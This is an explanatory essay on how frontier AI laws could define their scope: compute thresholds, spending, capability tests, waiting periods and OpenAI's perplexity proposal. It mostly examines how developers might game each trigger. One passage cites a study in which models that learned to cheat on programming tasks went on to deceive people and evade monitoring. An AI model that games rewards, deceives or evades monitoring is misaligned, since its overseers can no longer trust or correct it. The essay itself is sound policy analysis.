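Cooley, Lapowsky and Maldonado discuss who the laws leave out, but none of them names a developer that kept a model below 10^26 FLOP to avoid the duties. This is weak evidence that nobody has done so, because California's law has been in force for less than a year and doesn't require developers to publish their training compute. The compulsory report on a frontier model lists languages and intended uses instead, and a developer below the line doesn't have to file one.

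As with the EU's line, outsiders can only estimate a model's compute, and the error is often too large to show whether the model is over the line. Economists found bunching among mergers because they had thousands of deals with known prices. With a few dozen models near the line, they would struggle to detect bunching even if every developer published an exact figure.

Even a confirmed figure of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP would not show whether a developer stopped training in order to stay below the line. It might have stopped because its budget ran out or the model had stopped improving. An internal document could show the reason, and California protects certain employees who report violations of SB 53. But staying below the line is not a violation, so an employee who disclosed such a document might not be protected.

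The incentive to stay below the line is also fairly weak at present. For a start-up like Developer B, crossing it means publishing a short report and disclosing serious incidents. A company that can spend $140 million on a training run is unlikely to accept a worse model to avoid that. A large company has more to gain from staying below the line, because its first frontier model triggers the requirements for the framework, the risk summaries and, in Illinois, the audits. But most of the largest developers have already crossed the line with earlier models, so keeping the next one below it would not free them from the law.

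## Proposals to replace compute as the trigger

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer under the American laws because of another model, but several of its leading models fall below the compute threshold.

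Critics of compute have proposed three replacements: a company's spending, a model's capabilities, and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

| What it measures | Who measures it | When they have the answer | An easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI development | the company's accountants | when it sets its budget or closes its accounts | record the cost under another heading |
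| Capability | the developer or outside testers | after training, sometimes long after | test the model half-heartedly |
| Perplexity | the developer, so far on its own private text | at the end of pre-training | teach the model to predict some text badly |

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a frontier AI law should cover large developers rather than particular models. In their sample text, a company is a "covered frontier developer" if it spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must involve advanced models trained on extensive and diverse data, and must aim at roughly human ability or better across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and a legislature could instead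 count only spending on compute.

Proponents of regulating companies instead of models accept that law needs proxies, but think a company is the better target because many of the dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might run hundreds of small models together, all well below a compute threshold. Or it might let a highly capable agent interact with a weaker model that knows dangerous biology.

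Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates banks largely as companies rather than product by product, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. The law can approve medicines one at a time because what a maker does after a medicine leaves the factory rarely makes that medicine more dangerous.

A spending trigger should also stay useful longer than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change less often than their models do and legislators can follow a budget more easily than a training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier when they wrote. A company that budgets $3 billion for AI research would also know at the start of the year that the law covers it.

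Coverage is less clear for a company near the threshold. Suppose a developer spends $900 million on training, researchers and data, and $200 million on chips that run its chatbot. It also uses the chatbot's conversations to train its next model. If a tenth of the chip spending counts as research, the total is $920 million and the company is not covered. If three-quarters counts, the total is $1.05 billion and the company is covered. Accountants could defend either share, just as they could defend more than one interest rate for the printing company's lease.

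The sample text also applies to "an individual or entity" without combining the spending of affiliates, so two sister companies that each spent $600 million could argue that neither was in scope. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a law may need to treat closely related entities as a group. California's revenue test already does this.

The main objection to a spending trigger is that small firms with capable models would escape it. Developer B in the earlier example spent about $280 million on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. California's law gives it light duties, but under a $1 billion trigger it would have none unless its other research cost more than $720 million. Developer C, which distilled another company's frontier model for about $28 million, would be even further below the threshold. Lowering the trigger to $100 million would cover B, but also any large company that spends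 that much on mediocre models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan see the exemption of small companies as an advantage, because it spares start-ups and saves the government's few experts for the firms that matter most. As with a compute threshold, this defence works better for a law meant to reveal emerging risks, which is mainly what they want, than for one meant to prevent harm. A law meant to prevent harm would miss capable small firms if it exempted them. The FRONTIER Act in Congress doesn't fill this gap, because it adds a spending test to the compute threshold instead of replacing it.

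### Regulating what a model can do

Compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. The Institute for Law and AI, in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, warns that definitions with several layers of proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose. A definition based on capability removes one layer. If lawmakers worry that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, testing whether it can do so addresses that worry more directly than counting the arithmetic operations used to train it.

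Executive Order 14110 included a definition based on capability as well as its better-known compute threshold. The definition covered models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop biological weapons. The threshold of 10^26 operations was a placeholder until the Commerce Department set technical conditions.

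California's SB 1047 also had a capability test at first. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP on common benchmarks. This test would probably have covered the Claude models that McCandlish described. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature replaced the test with a cost floor of $100 million. The Institute for Law and AI points out that the capability test would have widened the bill's coverage to include capable models trained with little compute, while the cost floor narrowed it by excluding cheap models trained with a lot.

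A developer can estimate compute from its plans, but it can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Later training or better tools can then raise the model's score. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. A capability trigger therefore suits duties that begin at release much better than duties that should begin before training, such as protecting the model from theft.

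A capability test is less exact than a measure of compute. Suppose a law covers any model that can complete 60 percent of a certain class of dangerous tasks, and testers try 100 of them. A model whose true rate is exactly 60 percent will usually score between 50 and 70. The testers would need about 2,300 tasks to narrow that range to between 58 and 62 percent. The score also depends on the tools and time the model is given. A model might complete 52 tasks with a simple prompt and 66 with a search engine and an hour to work, so the law would have to specify which result counts.

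A developer that wants to stay out of scope could choose the simple prompt. It could also avoid testing for the ability, since the law would impose duties on whoever found it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this perverse incentive could be especially harmful because the public currently depends on large developers to find out what their models can do.

Benchmarks also go out of date, because a test is no use for comparing models once most new ones get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) handles this by estimating the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models together, so that models can share one scale without all taking the same tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses this method. A law could set its threshold as a score on such an index, and old benchmarks could then be replaced without changing the threshold. However, an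 average across many subjects may hide unusually strong ability in biology.

Somebody would still have to maintain the definition, and one proposal in 2026 was to give this job to a federal body. The Institute for Law and AI describes a workable arrangement in which Congress enacts a broad definition and an agency writes and updates a more detailed one. Agencies can act faster than Congress and have more technical expertise, but their definitions are easier to challenge in court. American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and they expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of major importance. A body that updated the definition every year would therefore need a statute that explicitly authorised it to do so.

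### When a new model is much stronger

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a rule triggered by a jump in capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limits, a developer that had trained a much stronger model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

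Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026) quotes the pledge in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. The pledge applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". That phrase could cover any model slightly better than its predecessors, and it is unclear whether it covers a model that is Anthropic's best but behind a competitor's.

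Two worked hypotheticals, which are not part of Amodei's plan, could narrow this down. In both, a developer's best model in use completes 40 of 100 AI research tasks without help, and a new model scores much higher on a general capability index.

- Illustration 1: the new model completes 70 of the research tasks. The developer must wait, because with this model its researchers could finish the next one much sooner, before evaluators had examined this one properly.
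- Illustration 2: the new model completes 42 of the research tasks, and its higher general score comes from medicine and law. The developer need not wait, because the model would hardly speed up AI research, which is what the rule is meant to slow.

Only the research score changes between the cases, which shows that the general index does not decide the outcome. The outcome for a model that completes 55 tasks is still arguable, but it follows from the reason given in the first case that the developer should ask how much sooner the next model would arrive.

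A developer could evade the rule by improving its models in small steps. If it trained models that completed 46, 52, 58, 64 and 70 tasks, none would be much stronger than the one before. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one in use 90 days earlier. The inside evaluators in Amodei's plan could check the scores, which would reduce the developer's temptation to test half-heartedly.

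Even a well-defined trigger might achieve little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a forecasting model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were short because researchers carry on with the previous model during the wait, and that model is only slightly behind. By that reasoning, a wait matters most when the new model is far ahead of the old one, which is a good reason to limit the rule to large jumps in capability.

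### How perplexity works

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as confidence in safeguards grows, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, as its chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to cross such a limit yet, and it would not define who a law covers, but a legislature could use perplexity for either purpose.

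During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. To find its perplexity, a tester gives it text it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next:

Perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Here N is the number of words and each p is one of those probabilities. Take the sentence "Batteries can catch fire" and two invented models:

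| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| can | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| catch | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| fire | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All four multiplied | 1/256 | 1/64 |
| Perplexity (fourth root of 256 or 64) | 4 | 2.8 |

Model A's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Model B predicts better, so its perplexity is lower. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pre-training loss, which is 1.39 for A and 1.04 for B.

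OpenAI measures its models on its own internal source code (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*). The log-perplexities in the first column below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two columns of figures follow from the formula, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI links to it |
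|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37 percent | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40 percent | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47 percent | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50 percent | further transformative abilities, which it expects |

Small differences in log-perplexity therefore accompany large differences in ability, and lately it has fallen quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate. At the new rate it would take less than five months, leaving a regulator little time to reconsider a limit.

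Perplexity has an advantage over compute because a limit on it could cover efficient models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If a developer finds a better algorithm and trains an equally good predictor with a tenth of the computation, the compute count falls but the perplexity does not change.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

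The first is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from a Japanese news site, lists these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
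| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model, so it would have been both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Caputo (2025) had already made a similar objection to laws that rely on the scale of pre-training in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. But the American compute count includes reinforcement learning, so perplexity is the narrower measure in this respect.

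Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary, connects this with a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that developers could also use the time to find better training methods.

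Kaplan would instead combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the risks than compute is, but outsiders can't check the index used for the comparison. It builds on Epoch AI's method but uses mostly internal benchmarks, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

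OpenAI does not appear to have answered Kaplan by early December, but Pachocki had already conceded part of the argument. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledged, including progress outside pre-training and the difficulty of comparing companies. It also quotes him as basing the limits on "perplexity and other measurements". The two companies therefore disagree more about how much weight to give perplexity than about whether to use several measures.

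Ivanov's estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* suggests that Kaplan's first objection is serious but does not defeat the proposal. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability among leading models (95 percent range: 35 to 75 percent). If leading companies' private models behaved the same way, a limit on perplexity could roughly halve the speed of progress but not stop it. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially once a limit gave developers a reason to concentrate on improving models in other ways.

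### Gaming a prediction score

A developer under a perplexity limit wants its model to look like a worse predictor than it is. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing it. The model's perplexity on such text is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. A subtler change would also raise perplexity. If Model A gave "fire" a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 2, its perplexity on the four-word sentence would rise from 4 to about 34.

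A model's perplexity also depends on how it splits text into tokens, the units it reads instead of words, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose two models both give the battery sentence a total probability of 1/256, but one splits it into four tokens and the other into eight. Their perplexities are 4 and 2, although they predict the sentence equally well. A developer could therefore raise its model's perplexity by using longer tokens. Testers could prevent this by averaging over characters instead, since the number of characters is the same for every model.

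Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors would catch the crude tricks by reading the training code and data, and could briefly retrain a model to reveal abilities its developer had hidden. They are less sure about a company that starts training for something other than next-token prediction, because it might have good technical reasons for the change. They also worry that developers would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force, and that someone could steal those algorithms or use them all at once when the limit was lifted.

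They would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and they point out that Pachocki named no such party. They believe an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so for now outsiders can compare the slopes of their loss curves but not the heights.
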